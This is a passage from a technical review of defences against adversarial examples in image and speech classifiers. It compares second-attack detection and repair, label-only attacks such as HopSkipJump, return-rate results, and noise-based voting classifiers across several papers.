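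Worzyk and Kramer concluded from the difference in averages that a threshold length should be able to separate adversarial images from natural ones. The comparison does not establish this, because a confidence interval for an average gets narrower as the sample grows, however widely the individual lengths vary. With 1,000 images in each group and equal spread, the two intervals stop overlapping once the averages differ by 0.16 standard deviations. If the lengths followed normal distributions that far apart, the best threshold would classify only about 53% of the images correctly. The real differences may have been much larger, but the paper did not test a detector.

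Worzyk and Kramer turned the idea into a defence in a second 2018 paper, *Adversarials−1: Defending by Attacking*. According to the summary in *Adversarials−1 in Speech Recognition*, by Worzyk, Niewerth and Kramer, the defender attacks every incoming image and uses the difference between the two versions to decide whether the image was already adversarial. If it was, an untargeted attack pushes it over the nearest decision boundary, on the assumption that the original class is the most likely one on the other side. Worzyk's doctoral thesis, *Adversarials−1* (2020), also describes detection followed by repair.

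The speech paper tests how well this carries over to recordings of ten spoken words. A decision tree trained on the size of the changes distinguished attacked recordings from untouched ones with 99.85% accuracy in its best setting. Recovering the original word was harder. The available attacks on speech were all targeted, so they could not just push a recording across the nearest class boundary. Worzyk and colleagues instead attacked each recording towards all ten words, ten times per word, and had a classifier guess the original word from the resulting changes. The most frequent guess was right for 67.6% of the attacked recordings.

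Other detectors measure the difficulty of the second attack in different ways. Morimoto and colleagues describe one called Attack as Defense, which counts the steps an iterative attack needs to change the label and compares this count with those for known natural and adversarial images. Another, Attackdist, uses the length of the perturbation. It assumes that the attacker found a nearly optimal perturbation and that an optimal perturbation ends near the boundary. One can try to prove the second assumption for a particular attack.

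### Why the CW attack ends at the boundary

Rottmann, Maag and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack*, gave such a proof for the L2 version of CW. They wrote the untargeted attack on an image x₀ as the minimisation of

F(x) = ‖x − x₀‖² + a · max(original class's logit − highest rival logit, 0)

This is the untargeted version of the CW formula given earlier, with a in place of c and κ set to 0. The second term, the label term, falls to zero once another class's score reaches the label's.

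The proof covers networks with ReLU activations. These networks divide pixel space into a finite number of flat-sided pieces, and the logits are linear within each piece. The attack moves downhill on F in steps that shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that their total length grows without bound. An existing theorem on such descent shows that the attack converges to a stationary point, where the gradients of the two terms cancel.

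If an attack succeeds, its limit must be on the decision boundary. Once the label has changed, only a shorter perturbation can lower F, so the limit cannot be strictly inside the wrong-class region. A successful attack does not end inside the original class's region either. The limit may not be the boundary point nearest the original image, because the theorem guarantees only a stationary point.

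Real attacks stop after a finite number of steps, so suppose the first attack stops at xₖ, less than ε from its limit x*. The second attack starts at xₖ and minimises the same kind of sum, with the wrong label in place of the original one and a constant b in place of a. It stops as soon as the label changes. Rottmann and colleagues proved that the second attack never gets more than 3ε from x*.

If the second attack drifts to a point between 2ε and 3ε from x*, the distance term pulls it back towards xₖ. Because xₖ is within ε of x*, this pull also brings the attack closer to x*. The label term is positive at the current point, zero at x*, and linear in between, so its downhill direction also leads closer to x*. A small enough step therefore reduces the distance to x*. The steps are also too short to jump across the band between 2ε and 3ε, so the attack stays within 3ε of x*.

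The second perturbation is therefore at most eight times as long as the distance from xₖ to x*. If the first attack stopped 0.001 from its limit, the second perturbation would be no longer than 0.008. For comparison, the average CW perturbation on CIFAR-10 was 0.33 in Carlini and Wagner's tests.

The result depends on these assumptions:

- The network uses ReLU activations, and both attacks use L2 distance with the confidence setting κ at 0.
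- The stationary points of the first attack are isolated from one another. Rottmann and colleagues derive this from a large enough a and from the linear independence of the label term's gradients in the pieces that meet at the point.
- The first attack succeeds and runs long enough for the ball of radius 3ε around x* to fit inside the linear pieces that meet at x*, and inside the allowed range of pixel values.
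- The label term is not flat inside any piece, and no joint between pieces coincides with the decision boundary. The paper argues that this should almost always hold for trained networks.
- The second attack takes small enough steps and uses a large enough b. If b is too small, the pull back to xₖ can stop it before it crosses.

A natural image almost never lies exactly on a decision boundary, so its distance to the boundary is above zero. For an image produced by a CW attack, the second perturbation shrinks toward zero as the number of steps in the first attack grows. The lengths for attacked and natural images therefore separate completely, so the attacker's effort to keep the first perturbation small makes the image easy to detect.

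The paper derives the statement about natural images from a continuous probability density over pixel space. Images on a thin data manifold would not have such a density, but this matters little here because the argument only requires that images almost never lie exactly on a boundary.

### Two classes and many classes

The theorem limits how far the second attack goes but not which class it reaches. With two classes, an image that leaves the wrong class has to enter the true one, so return is guaranteed once the first attack has come close enough to the boundary. With more classes, return is not guaranteed, because a third class's region can also meet the boundary near x*.

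Even so, most images should return to their true class after an untargeted CW attack. A third class could prevent this only if its boundary passed very near x*. Otherwise, a small enough ball around x* contains only two labels. However, the ball may have to be very small, and the theorem doesn't show when the first attack has run long enough.

After a targeted first attack, the class across the boundary may not be the true one. Rottmann and colleagues found that the return rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 99.94% to 73.32% when the first CW attack was targeted.

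### Tests of the theorem

Rottmann and colleagues first used a problem small enough to check the assumptions directly. They trained a network with eight hidden neurons to separate two crescent-shaped clouds of points on a plane and mapped its linear pieces on a fine grid. Whenever the first attack ended within ε of its limit, the second attack stayed within 3ε, even where the ball did not fit inside the linear pieces. The return rate rose towards 100% as the first attack took more steps.

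On CIFAR-10, the limit points could no longer be computed or the assumptions checked, but the pattern was similar. After 1,024 steps of the first attack, only five images failed to return to their true class. Three kept their wrong label and two moved to a third class.

They then ran Carlini and Wagner's own code at its default settings, with 1,000 steps per attack. The code has separate versions for L2, L∞ and L0, which counts how many values change. The CIFAR-10 network had four convolutional layers and two dense ones, and the ImageNet network was a pretrained Inception model. The table gives the results when both attacks used the same distance measure.

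| Distance measure | CIFAR-10 images returned | Rate | ImageNet images returned | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 4,994 of 5,000 | 99.88% | 500 of 500 | 100% |
| L2 | 4,997 of 5,000 | 99.94% | 486 of 500 | 97.2% |
| L∞ | 995 of 1,000 | 99.5% | 488 of 500 | 97.6% |

The second attack changed the label in every test, so the 14 ImageNet photographs that did not return to their true class under L2 must have moved to a third class. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of them similar, such as breeds of dog, so one might have expected this to happen more often.

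Worzyk and Kramer reported return rates of 97.7% on CIFAR-10 and 96.6% on ImageNet for CW followed by CW. Rottmann and colleagues later mistakenly described the earlier results as limited to MNIST. The two papers used different code and found similar rates, so the result for this pair of attacks is fairly secure.

To test detection, they attacked half of the images, then ran a CW attack on every image and compared the lengths of the perturbations. They measured how well the lengths separated the two groups with the AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked image needs a shorter perturbation than a randomly chosen natural one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The columns show the distance measure used in the first attack.

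| Dataset and second attack | L0 first | L2 first | L∞ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L0 | 91.86% | 99.62% | 99.64% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 91.25% | 99.13% | 99.17% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 89.23% | 96.81% | 96.29% |
| ImageNet, L0 | 98.73% | 99.30% | 99.73% |
| ImageNet, L2 | 95.82% | 96.04% | 96.75% |
| ImageNet, L∞ | 96.31% | 94.55% | 95.61% |

The defender does not need to know which distance measure the attacker used, since the mixed pairs do about as well as the matching ones. The weakest results come from L0 attacks on CIFAR-10. Rottmann and colleagues suggest that L0 attacks do worse because they move in coarse steps, changing each pixel as much as possible, so they are less likely to end right at the boundary.

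A detector in use needs a single threshold. With L2 on CIFAR-10, the threshold that gave most weight to catching attacks missed 183 of 5,000 attacked images and wrongly flagged 208 of 5,000 natural ones, an accuracy of 96.1%. These counts come from the paper's table and match that accuracy, but the paper's text gives 56 and 16, which don't. If only one image in a hundred were adversarial, rather than half, as in this test, about four in five flagged images would be false alarms.

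Rottmann and colleagues also cite a detector that runs a second attack but measures how much the network's output probabilities change instead of the distance in pixel space. In a separate study, it reached 97.9% accuracy against the same kind of attack.

All of these tests used CW with κ at 0. A larger κ leaves the image deeper inside the wrong class, so the second perturbation no longer shrinks to zero, however long the first attack runs. Rottmann and colleagues left larger values of κ for later work, although they expected CW's efficiency to remain noticeable. They did not claim that attackers cannot get around the detector.

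### One point among many

For CW images, the two papers show that a point of the true class lies very close to the adversarial image and that someone without the original can find it. However, the return rates give the share of images that return to their true class, not the share of points around an image that belong to that class.

The rate at which a second attack returns adversarial images to their true class does not show that the wrong-class region is thin. If an 8 altered to be labelled 3 is just past a flat boundary, a second attack would return it to 8 every time, yet more than half of the points in any ball centred on it would be labelled 3. The attack would also return it every time if the region labelled 3 were so thin that nearly all the surrounding points were labelled 8. Telling these cases apart requires sampling many points around the image.

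Returning an adversarial image to its true class does not bring it much closer to the original image. If the first perturbation has length 0.33 and the second has length 0.008, the returned image is between 0.322 and 0.338 from the original. The second attack can also change the image's distance from the data manifold by at most 0.008, and neither paper measured that distance before or after the attack.

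## Second attacks on targeted, black-box and adversarially trained cases

CW images return to their true class so often because the attack follows the network's gradients to the decision boundary and stops there. Many attackers cannot compute gradients because they can only send images to the network and read its outputs. Some need the network to choose a particular wrong class, or face a network trained to resist attacks. Any of these conditions could leave the adversarial image deeper inside the wrong class or next to a third class.

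### Attacks that see only the label

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack, which needs only the label that the network outputs for each picture. It starts from an image that already has a wrong label and moves towards the original. For a handwritten 8, the steps are:

1. Fill an image with random pixel values, and try again until the network outputs something other than 8. For a targeted attack, start from any picture that the network assigns to the target class, such as a real 3.
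2. Take a small step in a random direction, and adjust it so that the distance to the 8 stays the same.
3. If the label is still wrong, take a small step straight towards the 8.
4. Keep the new image if its label is still wrong. Otherwise, go back to the previous image. Then repeat from step 2.

The attack adjusts both step sizes as it runs. Next to a flat boundary, about half of the sideways steps should leave the image with the wrong label. If far fewer do, the attack shortens them, and if half or more do, it lengthens them. It also shortens the steps towards the original when too many of them fail, and it has converged once their size reaches zero.

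This stopping rule leaves the image close to the boundary. The attack continues while steps toward the 8 succeed, and those steps keep failing only when the boundary is in the way.

Brendel and colleagues compared the attack with three that use gradients. The table shows their results converted to median L2 lengths, for pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet (Inception v3) |
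|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 5.74 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| DeepFool | 1.84 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| CW | 1.31 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Boundary Attack | 1.68 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The Boundary Attack gets about as close to the original as DeepFool and CW do, although it never sees a gradient.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright's HopSkipJump attack of 2020 also uses only labels, but it estimates the boundary's orientation. Starting from an image at the boundary, it tries many small random changes and records which ones keep the wrong label. The average of the changes that keep it, minus the average of those that lose it, points roughly perpendicular to the boundary and into the wrong-class region. The attack takes a step in that direction, then runs a binary search along the line from the new image to the original, repeatedly halving the line and keeping the half whose ends fall on different sides of the boundary.

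Halving a line of length 20 ten times leaves a gap of 0.02 between the last wrongly labeled image and the first correctly labeled one. The depth of the final image is therefore at most 0.02, even if the attack's direction was poor and the image is still far from the original.

As with other minimal attacks, the class just across the decision boundary is the true class after an untargeted attack, but after a targeted attack it may be neither the true class nor the target class.

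### Return rates for seven attacks

Morimoto and colleagues measured return rates for HopSkipJump and six other attacks. Five of the other six (FGSM, BIM, DeepFool, CW and JSMA) use gradients. The sixth, LocalSearch, uses the network's output probabilities. It repeatedly alters a few pixels, keeps the version that most lowers the probability of the original label, and stops when the label changes.

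For each attack on each dataset, the researchers collected 1,000 images that the network labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks used a design from an earlier study, and the ImageNet network was VGG-19. The researchers attacked every image again with FGSM, BIM and DeepFool, without using the original image or its label. The table shows the return rates with DeepFool as the second attack.

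| First attack (untargeted) | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.3% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| BIM | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| DeepFool | 94.4% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| CW | 100% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| JSMA | 98.7% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| LocalSearch | 93.9% | 91.3% | 98.7% |
| HopSkipJump | 100% | 99.1% | 99.7% |

Across the three second attacks, the rates ranged from 91.1% to 100%, and switching the second attack never changed a rate by more than 3.4 percentage points. LocalSearch had the lowest rates on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which Morimoto and colleagues attribute to its lack of a mechanism for finding the edge of the boundary.

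The paper describes the second attack as running until the label changes, but the settings include limits. FGSM could raise ε to 1, which is enough to turn a black picture white. BIM had ten steps and a budget of 0.3 per pixel value, and DeepFool had 100 steps. With limits this loose, a high return rate does not by itself show that the true class was near.

A further test on CIFAR-10, which limited the second FGSM attack to a change of 0.001 per value (about a quarter of one brightness level), gives better evidence. For every first attack except LocalSearch, 98.1% to 100% of the images still returned to their true class. For LocalSearch, the rate fell from 91.1% to 76.2%.

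Saving an image as an ordinary file rounds each value to one of 256 levels, which can shift it by up to 0.002. That is more than the change allowed in this test, so saving might cause some of these adversarial images to lose their wrong label.

In speech recognition, at least 97.9% of adversarial examples also returned to their true class in a test of five gradient-based attacks on 1,000 recordings of ten spoken commands. A much smaller share returned in the earlier speech test by Worzyk and colleagues, but the first attacks in that test were all targeted.

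Morimoto and colleagues also compared second attacks with an earlier repair method by Kao and colleagues, which finds the parts of the image that most influenced the network's answer and modifies or removes them. On CIFAR-10, that method recovered the true class for 58.1% of FGSM images and 93.6% of CW images, while second attacks recovered it for at least 99% of each. The figures for the earlier method came from its own paper, so the two methods were not tested on the same images.

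A second attack turns a correctly labelled natural image into an adversarial one, so this kind of repair needs a detector to pick out the adversarial images first. Morimoto and colleagues used Attack as Defense, the detector that counts the steps needed to change a label. One version of the combined system for CIFAR-10 gave the true class for 89.0% of adversarial images and 86.6% of natural ones.

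For FGSM images, the combined system's rate was only 63.9%. The detector missed about a fifth of them, and the second attack returned 79% of the detected images to their true class, compared with 99% in the main experiment. This test used different networks and the detector paper's set-up, and either could explain the difference.

### Distance to the boundary and distance to the original

Return rates alone do not show whether these images are near their originals or only near a boundary. The next table compares the images' average distance from their originals with the average length of DeepFool's second perturbation. DeepFool searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class, so that length is a reasonable estimate of an image's distance from the boundary.

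The last column gives the cosine between the second perturbation and the reverse of the first. It is 1 if the second attack exactly retraces the first, and 0 if the two perturbations are perpendicular.

| First attack | CIFAR-10: to original | CIFAR-10: second step | ImageNet: to original | ImageNet: second step | ImageNet: cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1.139 | 0.0032 | 1.184 | 0.0044 | 0.319 |
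| BIM | 0.270 | 0.0005 | 0.235 | 0.0008 | 0.500 |
| DeepFool | 0.196 | 0.0030 | 0.145 | 0.0004 | 0.780 |
| CW | 0.157 | 0.0003 | 0.154 | 0.0046 | 0.842 |
| JSMA | 0.724 | 0.0041 | 1.243 | 0.0009 | 0.029 |
| LocalSearch | 5.756 | 0.0194 | 6.369 | 0.0014 | 0.001 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.468 | 0.0006 | 23.074 | 0.0001 | 0.011 |

The lengths are less useful as a measure of depth when FGSM is the second attack. On all three datasets, the smallest lengths correspond to a change of about 0.00005 per value, evidently the software's minimum step.

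HopSkipJump on ImageNet shows most clearly that a tiny second perturbation can return an adversarial image to its true class even when the image is far from its original. The adversarial images were 23 L2 units from their originals on average, or about 15 brightness levels per value at VGG-19's usual input size. Morimoto and colleagues suggest that the attack sometimes failed to find a good adversarial image, so the average may combine many close images with some very distant ones. The second perturbation was more than 100,000 times shorter than the first, and 99.7% of the images returned. After returning, they were still about 23 units from their originals.

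The cosines help explain this. At the boundary point nearest to the original, the line perpendicular to the boundary leads straight back to the original. DeepFool steps along that perpendicular, so a cosine close to 1 means that the first attack ended near that point. On CIFAR-10, the cosine was 0.978 for CW and 0.342 for HopSkipJump. On ImageNet, HopSkipJump's cosine was 0.011, slightly above what two random directions would give. Its ImageNet images were on the boundary, but not near the point closest to the original.

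Morimoto and colleagues argue that a second attack can succeed with a cosine near zero if the wrong-class region bulges into the true-class region. A flat boundary would also be enough, as long as the true class is on the other side.

One MNIST result fits this pattern less well. DeepFool is a minimal attack, but its images needed second perturbations averaging 0.18 to 0.32, depending on the second attack, while CW images needed no more than 0.0015. The extra 2% that DeepFool adds to cross the boundary would account for only about 0.04. A few very deep images could have raised the average, but we can't confirm this from the published averages.

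### Targeted attacks

In a second experiment, Morimoto and colleagues ranked the classes by the network's output for the original image and aimed each first attack at the second, third, fourth or fifth class. They left out DeepFool and LocalSearch as first attacks. The second attack was still untargeted, since a defender would not know which class to aim for. The table shows return rates for first attacks aimed at the second- and fifth-ranked classes, again with DeepFool as the second attack.

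| First attack (targeted) | MNIST, 2nd | MNIST, 5th | CIFAR-10, 2nd | CIFAR-10, 5th | ImageNet, 2nd | ImageNet, 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 97.9% | 17.2% | 96.6% | 12.2% | 91.5% | 14.4% |
| BIM | 99.4% | 87.8% | 99.4% | 84.7% | 99.8% | 85.3% |
| CW | 99.5% | 93.7% | 99.7% | 84.5% | 98.7% | 81.3% |
| JSMA | 97.6% | 85.9% | 99.5% | 75.8% | 99.3% | 82.9% |
| HopSkipJump | 99.9% | 92.6% | 99.2% | 82.8% | 81.8% | 56.7% |

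Most images still returned to their true class, except those made with FGSM. With FGSM as both the first and second attack, the return rate on MNIST fell from 99.0% for the second-ranked class to 29.9% for the third and 17.2% for the fifth. On CIFAR-10, the rate for the fifth-ranked class was 12.2%, barely above the 11.1% expected from picking one of the nine other classes at random.

FGSM computes its direction once and then moves in a straight line, so it may need a large perturbation to reach an unlikely class. On MNIST, its average perturbation grew from 4.1 for the second-ranked class to 12.6 for the fifth, which is equivalent to changing every pixel by almost half the brightness range. CW's average perturbation grew only from 1.4 to 2.0.

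Morimoto and colleagues offer two explanations for the failures. Other classes may lie between the wrong class and the true one, so the second attack enters one of them first. Alternatively, the wrong and true classes may share a boundary, but the gradient leads the second attack away from it. Both explanations are consistent with the distance formula given earlier.

They used t-SNE to illustrate each explanation with a CIFAR-10 image from the FGSM attack on the fifth-ranked class. This method arranges high-dimensional points on a plane so that similar points end up close together. One image moved into a class that appeared between the wrong class and the true one. The other moved into a different class although the true class appeared close by. t-SNE distorts distances and does not show the real decision boundaries, so these examples do not establish how often each explanation applies.

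Distance from the original cannot explain all of the failures. Only 81.3% of CW images aimed at the fifth-ranked ImageNet class returned, though they were just 0.20 units from their originals, while 99.7% of untargeted HopSkipJump images returned from 23 units away. This is probably because only the untargeted search is sure to end at a boundary with the true class. That would also explain the low return rates for targeted HopSkipJump on ImageNet, where each search began at a random picture from the target class and ended 40 to 53 units from the original on average.

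### Networks trained on adversarial images

Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, tested a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training. The network labelled 8,492 of the 10,000 test images correctly. They attacked those images with 20 steps of PGD and a budget of 8 brightness levels, then attacked the labels of the resulting images.

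| Result of the first attack | Images | Label changed by second attack | Returned to true class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 2,908 | 2,889 (99%) | 1,928 (66%) |
| Correct label | 5,584 | 2,551 (46%) | – |

A second attack changed the wrong label of almost every adversarial image, but 961 of them moved to another wrong class. The images that had survived the first attack were much harder to change, even though that attack had already pushed them towards a wrong class.

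The 66% return rate with a fixed-budget first attack is much higher than the rate Worzyk and Kramer found for BIM on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, but Wu and colleagues do not give the budget of the second attack. If it was also 8 brightness levels, the second attack could have moved each image as far as the first attack did, and the result would show that the true class was reachable but not that it was especially near.

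Wu and colleagues explain the difference between the two groups by how quickly the network's outputs change. Adversarial training makes the true class's output change slowly around each training image, but does not do the same for the wrong classes. A small perturbation should therefore lower a wrong class's output more easily than the true class's.

Their repair method, Hedge Defense, relies on this difference. It adds a little random noise to the image and then takes 20 gradient steps to increase

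Σ −log p(c)

where p(c) is the network's probability for class c and the sum runs over all classes. This amounts to attacking every class at once. The wrong classes should give way first, because their outputs change faster, and the true class then gains probability. Unlike an ordinary second attack, the method needs no detector, since it left most natural images with their correct label. Accuracy on them fell only from 84.92% to 83.99%.

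The next table shows the share of test images labelled correctly after each attack, with and without Hedge Defense. The ordinary network had no adversarial training.

| First attack | TRADES | TRADES with Hedge | Ordinary | Ordinary with Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 55.83% | 58.99% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| CW, fixed budget | 54.47% | 69.98% | 0.00% | 15.66% |
| DeepFool | 58.15% | 71.30% | 0.83% | 74.71% |
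| FAB | 53.56% | 74.31% | 0.04% | 84.29% |
| Square | 59.45% | 74.71% | 0.39% | 56.37% |
| RayS | 59.69% | 73.94% | 0.04% | 79.43% |

FAB, like DeepFool, looks for the shortest perturbation. Square and RayS are black-box attacks that may query the network thousands of times for each image. To save time, they tend to stop at their first success, and Wu and colleagues say this is why the resulting images are easy to repair.

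The version of CW in this test maximised the gap between the scores of the wrong and true classes within a fixed budget, instead of looking for the shortest perturbation. On the ordinary network, Hedge Defense recovered far fewer of these images than of the FAB images.

None of the attacks in the table took Hedge Defense into account, so its gains may not hold against an adaptive attack.

Yan and Ng (2021), in *Adaptive Modeling Against Adversarial Attacks*, use a second attack only to narrow down the possible classes. They run an untargeted PGD attack on every incoming image and call the new label its neighbour class. If the image is natural or the first attack failed, its current label should be correct. If the first attack succeeded, they expect the neighbour class to be the true one. The true class should therefore usually be either the current label or the neighbour class.

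They then retrain the network briefly on training images from just those two classes and classify the incoming image again. If the second attack does not change the label, they skip the retraining. With one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, this raised accuracy under PGD from 46.8% to 64.5%. With a similar MNIST network, accuracy rose from 92.0% to 94.4%.

Judging roughly from the TRADES network's counts, the two labels include the true class for 88% of images. These are all 5,584 images that resisted the first attack and 1,928 of the others. The share is only 66% when the first attack succeeded, which is when the neighbour class matters. Yan and Ng also expect their reasoning to fail for some images that lie near more than two classes.

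### Why the results for BIM disagree

On CIFAR-10, BIM images returned to their true class only 0.26% of the time on average in Worzyk and Kramer's 2018 tests, but at least 99.7% of the time in the main experiment by Morimoto and colleagues. The choice of second attack is unlikely to explain the difference, because both studies used FGSM as a second attack and raised ε until the label changed. Under that attack, almost none of the BIM images returned in Worzyk and Kramer's tests, while all of them did in the later study.

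The first attacks are a more likely explanation. Both studies used default settings, but from different software libraries. Morimoto and colleagues list BIM's defaults as ten steps of 0.05 per value, with a total budget of 0.3. One step of that size across a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 length of about 2.8, yet their BIM images were on average only 0.27 from the originals.

The library therefore seems to have shrunk the steps, probably by searching for the smallest budget that worked. This is inferred from the lengths, since the paper's description of BIM doesn't mention such a search. If so, the paper's BIM behaved like a minimal attack, unlike the fixed-budget BIM of 2018.

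The results for PGD on the ordinary network support this explanation. PGD is closely related to BIM. With a fixed budget of 8 brightness levels, it can move a CIFAR-10 image by an L2 distance of up to 1.74, more than six times the average for the BIM images that returned. Hedge Defense recovered none of the PGD images, but the comparison is indirect because Hedge Defense differs from a second attack.

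In two other experiments, Morimoto and colleagues followed the set-ups of earlier papers instead of the library's defaults, and about 99% or more of the BIM images on CIFAR-10 still returned. Without the lengths of the perturbations, it is unclear whether these images were also close to the boundary. The 2018 and 2026 studies also used different networks. Running BIM on one network, with and without a search for the smallest budget, would separate the effect of distance to the boundary from that of the network.

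### Recovering the class from the wrong label

A defender can sometimes recover the original class without looking at nearby points. Li, Sánchez-Matilla and colleagues (2022), in *On the Reversibility of Adversarial Attacks*, did this using only the wrong label and a record of earlier attacks. For example, if most of the images that an attack turns into 3s were originally 8s, 8 is a good guess for the next image it turns into a 3.

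They built the record by attacking a set of images and grouping them by the wrong label j that resulted. For each possible original class k, they then computed

(1/D + Σ pₖ(x)) / (1 + nⱼ)

Here D is the number of classes, nⱼ is the number of images that received label j, and pₖ(x) is the network's probability for class k on the original image x. The sum runs over those nⱼ images. The guess for a new image with label j is the class with the highest value.

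On MNIST, this recovered the original class for 40% of images altered with untargeted FGSM, compared with 11% by chance. That is about twice the 2018 return rate for BIM images on MNIST under most of the second attacks. The comparison is rough because a different attack produced those images, but it shows that a modest return rate may have nothing to do with the surrounding points. The rates above 90% are much harder to explain this way.

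The method works because untargeted attacks tend to move images to predictable classes. On Places365, a set of photographs of 365 kinds of scene, DeepFool moved 66% of the images it altered to the class the network had ranked second. With the same network, the record gave the correct original class for 19% of DeepFool images. When Li and colleagues instead aimed FGSM at a random class, the rate fell to 0.3%, about the same as guessing.

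Recovery was also harder when the attack had to reach higher confidence. With untargeted FGSM on another Places365 network, the method recovered 15.8% of the original classes when the attack only had to produce a wrong label, but 8.3% when it had to give the wrong class a probability above 90%. Li and colleagues suggest that the attack often cannot reach such high confidence in the class it would normally pick, so it ends up in a less predictable one.

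## Adding random noise to adversarial images

Adding random noise to an adversarial image can show how common nearby points of the true class are, while a second attack looks for just one. If the network labels 6,000 of 10,000 noisy copies of the altered 8 as 8, it would assign the true class to about 60% of the points this noise can reach. The standard error of this estimate is about half a percentage point with 10,000 copies and five percentage points with 100.

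In thousands of dimensions, noisy copies of an image are all at nearly the same distance from it. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 puts almost every copy of a CIFAR-10 image between 0.53 and 0.58 away. Testing at one noise level therefore covers only a thin shell around the image and misses the points closer to it.

Symmetric noise moves at most half of the copies of an adversarial image across a flat boundary. If the true class is the most common prediction among the copies, the wrong class is a minority at that distance, and the boundary there bends or meets a third class.

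Some early work measured the fraction of adversarial images that returned to their true class, rather than the fraction of points around each image. Kurakin and colleagues called this fraction the "destruction rate" and measured it after transformations such as printing and photographing an image. *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2014) reports that noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, averaged over 20 runs, recovered more than 35% of adversarial images on a convolutional network, with little loss of accuracy on natural images. That noise also went into the network's hidden layers, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of noise in the pixels.

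### Noise scaled to the attack

*Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (Tabacof and Valle, 2015) examines whether adversarial images are isolated points or fill compact regions. It tests three classifiers: a logistic regression on MNIST (about 7.5% error), a convolutional network on MNIST (0.8% error), and OverFeat, a pretrained ImageNet network (14.2% top-five error, meaning the correct class is missing from its top five guesses).

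Their targeted attack minimised the length of the perturbation plus a weighted penalty for giving the target class a low probability. It searched by bisection for the smallest weight that still produced the target label, which should leave the image fairly close to the boundary. But unlike CW's penalty with κ = 0, theirs keeps falling after the label has changed, so the attack may push the image past the boundary.

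The experiment used 125 adversarial images for each classifier. For MNIST, these came from 125 test digits, each with one random target class. For ImageNet, they came from five photographs from each of five classes (such as bananas and volcanoes), with each photograph aimed at five wrong classes. The experiment included 100 noisy copies of every adversarial image and every original at each noise level. The variance of the noise ranged from 1/32 to 32 times the variance of the attack's pixel changes, so the noise had roughly 0.18 to 5.7 times the length of those changes.

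Tabacof and Valle plotted the share of noisy copies that kept the wrong label, returned to the true class or moved to a third class, but gave no figures for these shares. They inferred from the plots that noise must be considerably stronger than the adversarial perturbation to move an image completely out of the wrong class, especially on ImageNet. The regions around the original images were much more stable. Individual adversarial images also differed greatly, as some lost their wrong label under weak noise while others kept it at every noise level. Tabacof and Valle concluded that adversarial images are not necessarily isolated and that many lie in relatively dense regions.

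A flat boundary would produce most of these results. Suppose an attack leaves an image past the boundary by 2% of the perturbation's length, and the noise is as long as the perturbation. On MNIST, about 29% of the noisy copies would cross back. OverFeat's input has 146,523 values, so much less of the noise points towards the boundary, and fewer than one copy in a trillion would cross. The number of dimensions may therefore account for much of the difference between the datasets, which Tabacof and Valle read as a sign that MNIST classifiers are more resilient.

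One of their findings does not fit a flat boundary. With noise about as long as the perturbation, nearly every ImageNet image either kept its label in all 100 noisy copies or lost it in all of them, whereas the MNIST results varied gradually. A curved boundary could produce this pattern. ImageNet images have so many dimensions that the random differences between copies are tiny, so either almost all the copies cross the boundary or almost none do. MNIST images have fewer dimensions, so the differences are larger, which would make the transition more gradual.

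The logistic regression is a useful check because its boundary between any two classes is exactly flat. Weak noise returned more adversarial images to their true class for the logistic regression than for the convolutional network, but under strong noise more of the logistic regression's images stayed adversarial.

### The most common label in a cube

*Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification* (Cao and Gong, 2017) seems to report the opposite result. Cao and Gong picked one handwritten 0 from MNIST at random and altered it towards each of the other nine digits with the L2, L0 and L∞ versions of CW. They then drew 10,000 points from a hypercube around each of these 27 adversarial images, changing each pixel value by at most 0.3 and keeping it within the allowed range. For most of the images, the network labelled a majority of the points 0.

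Cao and Gong's observation came from a single digit, which is weak evidence for a general claim, so a wider test was needed. They built a classifier that draws 1,000 points from a cube around each image and outputs the most common label among them. They widened the cube in steps of 0.01 until the classifier's accuracy on 5,000 natural validation images fell below the network's own, then used the last size before the drop. At that size, each pixel value could change by up to 0.3 on MNIST and 0.02 on CIFAR-10. They used no adversarial images to choose these limits. On natural test images, the classifier matched the ordinary network's accuracy of 99.4% on MNIST and 90.1% on CIFAR-10.

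They attacked 100 correctly labelled images from each dataset, aiming each at all nine wrong classes, which gave up to 900 adversarial images per attack. The attacks targeted the ordinary network and did not account for the vote. The table shows how often the target class was still the most common label, and how many of the 100 originals had at least one altered version that got a wrong label.

| Attack | MNIST: target class won | MNIST: originals with a wrong vote | CIFAR-10: target class won | CIFAR-10: originals with a wrong vote |
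|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW, L2 | 0.2% | 19% | 2.6% | 16% |
| CW, L∞ | 0.1% | 12% | 2.7% | 17% |
| CW, L0 | 19.1% | 95% | 6.3% | 41% |
| BIM | 0.1% | 18% | 29% | 85% |
| FGSM | 11% | 80% | 50% | 100% |
| JSMA | 53% | 98% | 78% | 100% |

The true class sometimes lost the vote even where the target class rarely won. Only about two of the 900 CW L2 images on MNIST kept their target label, but 19 originals had at least one wrong vote, so most of the wrong votes must have gone to a third class. Together, the two columns imply that the true class won for between 81% and 98% of the CW L2 images on MNIST, and for between 84% and 97% on CIFAR-10.

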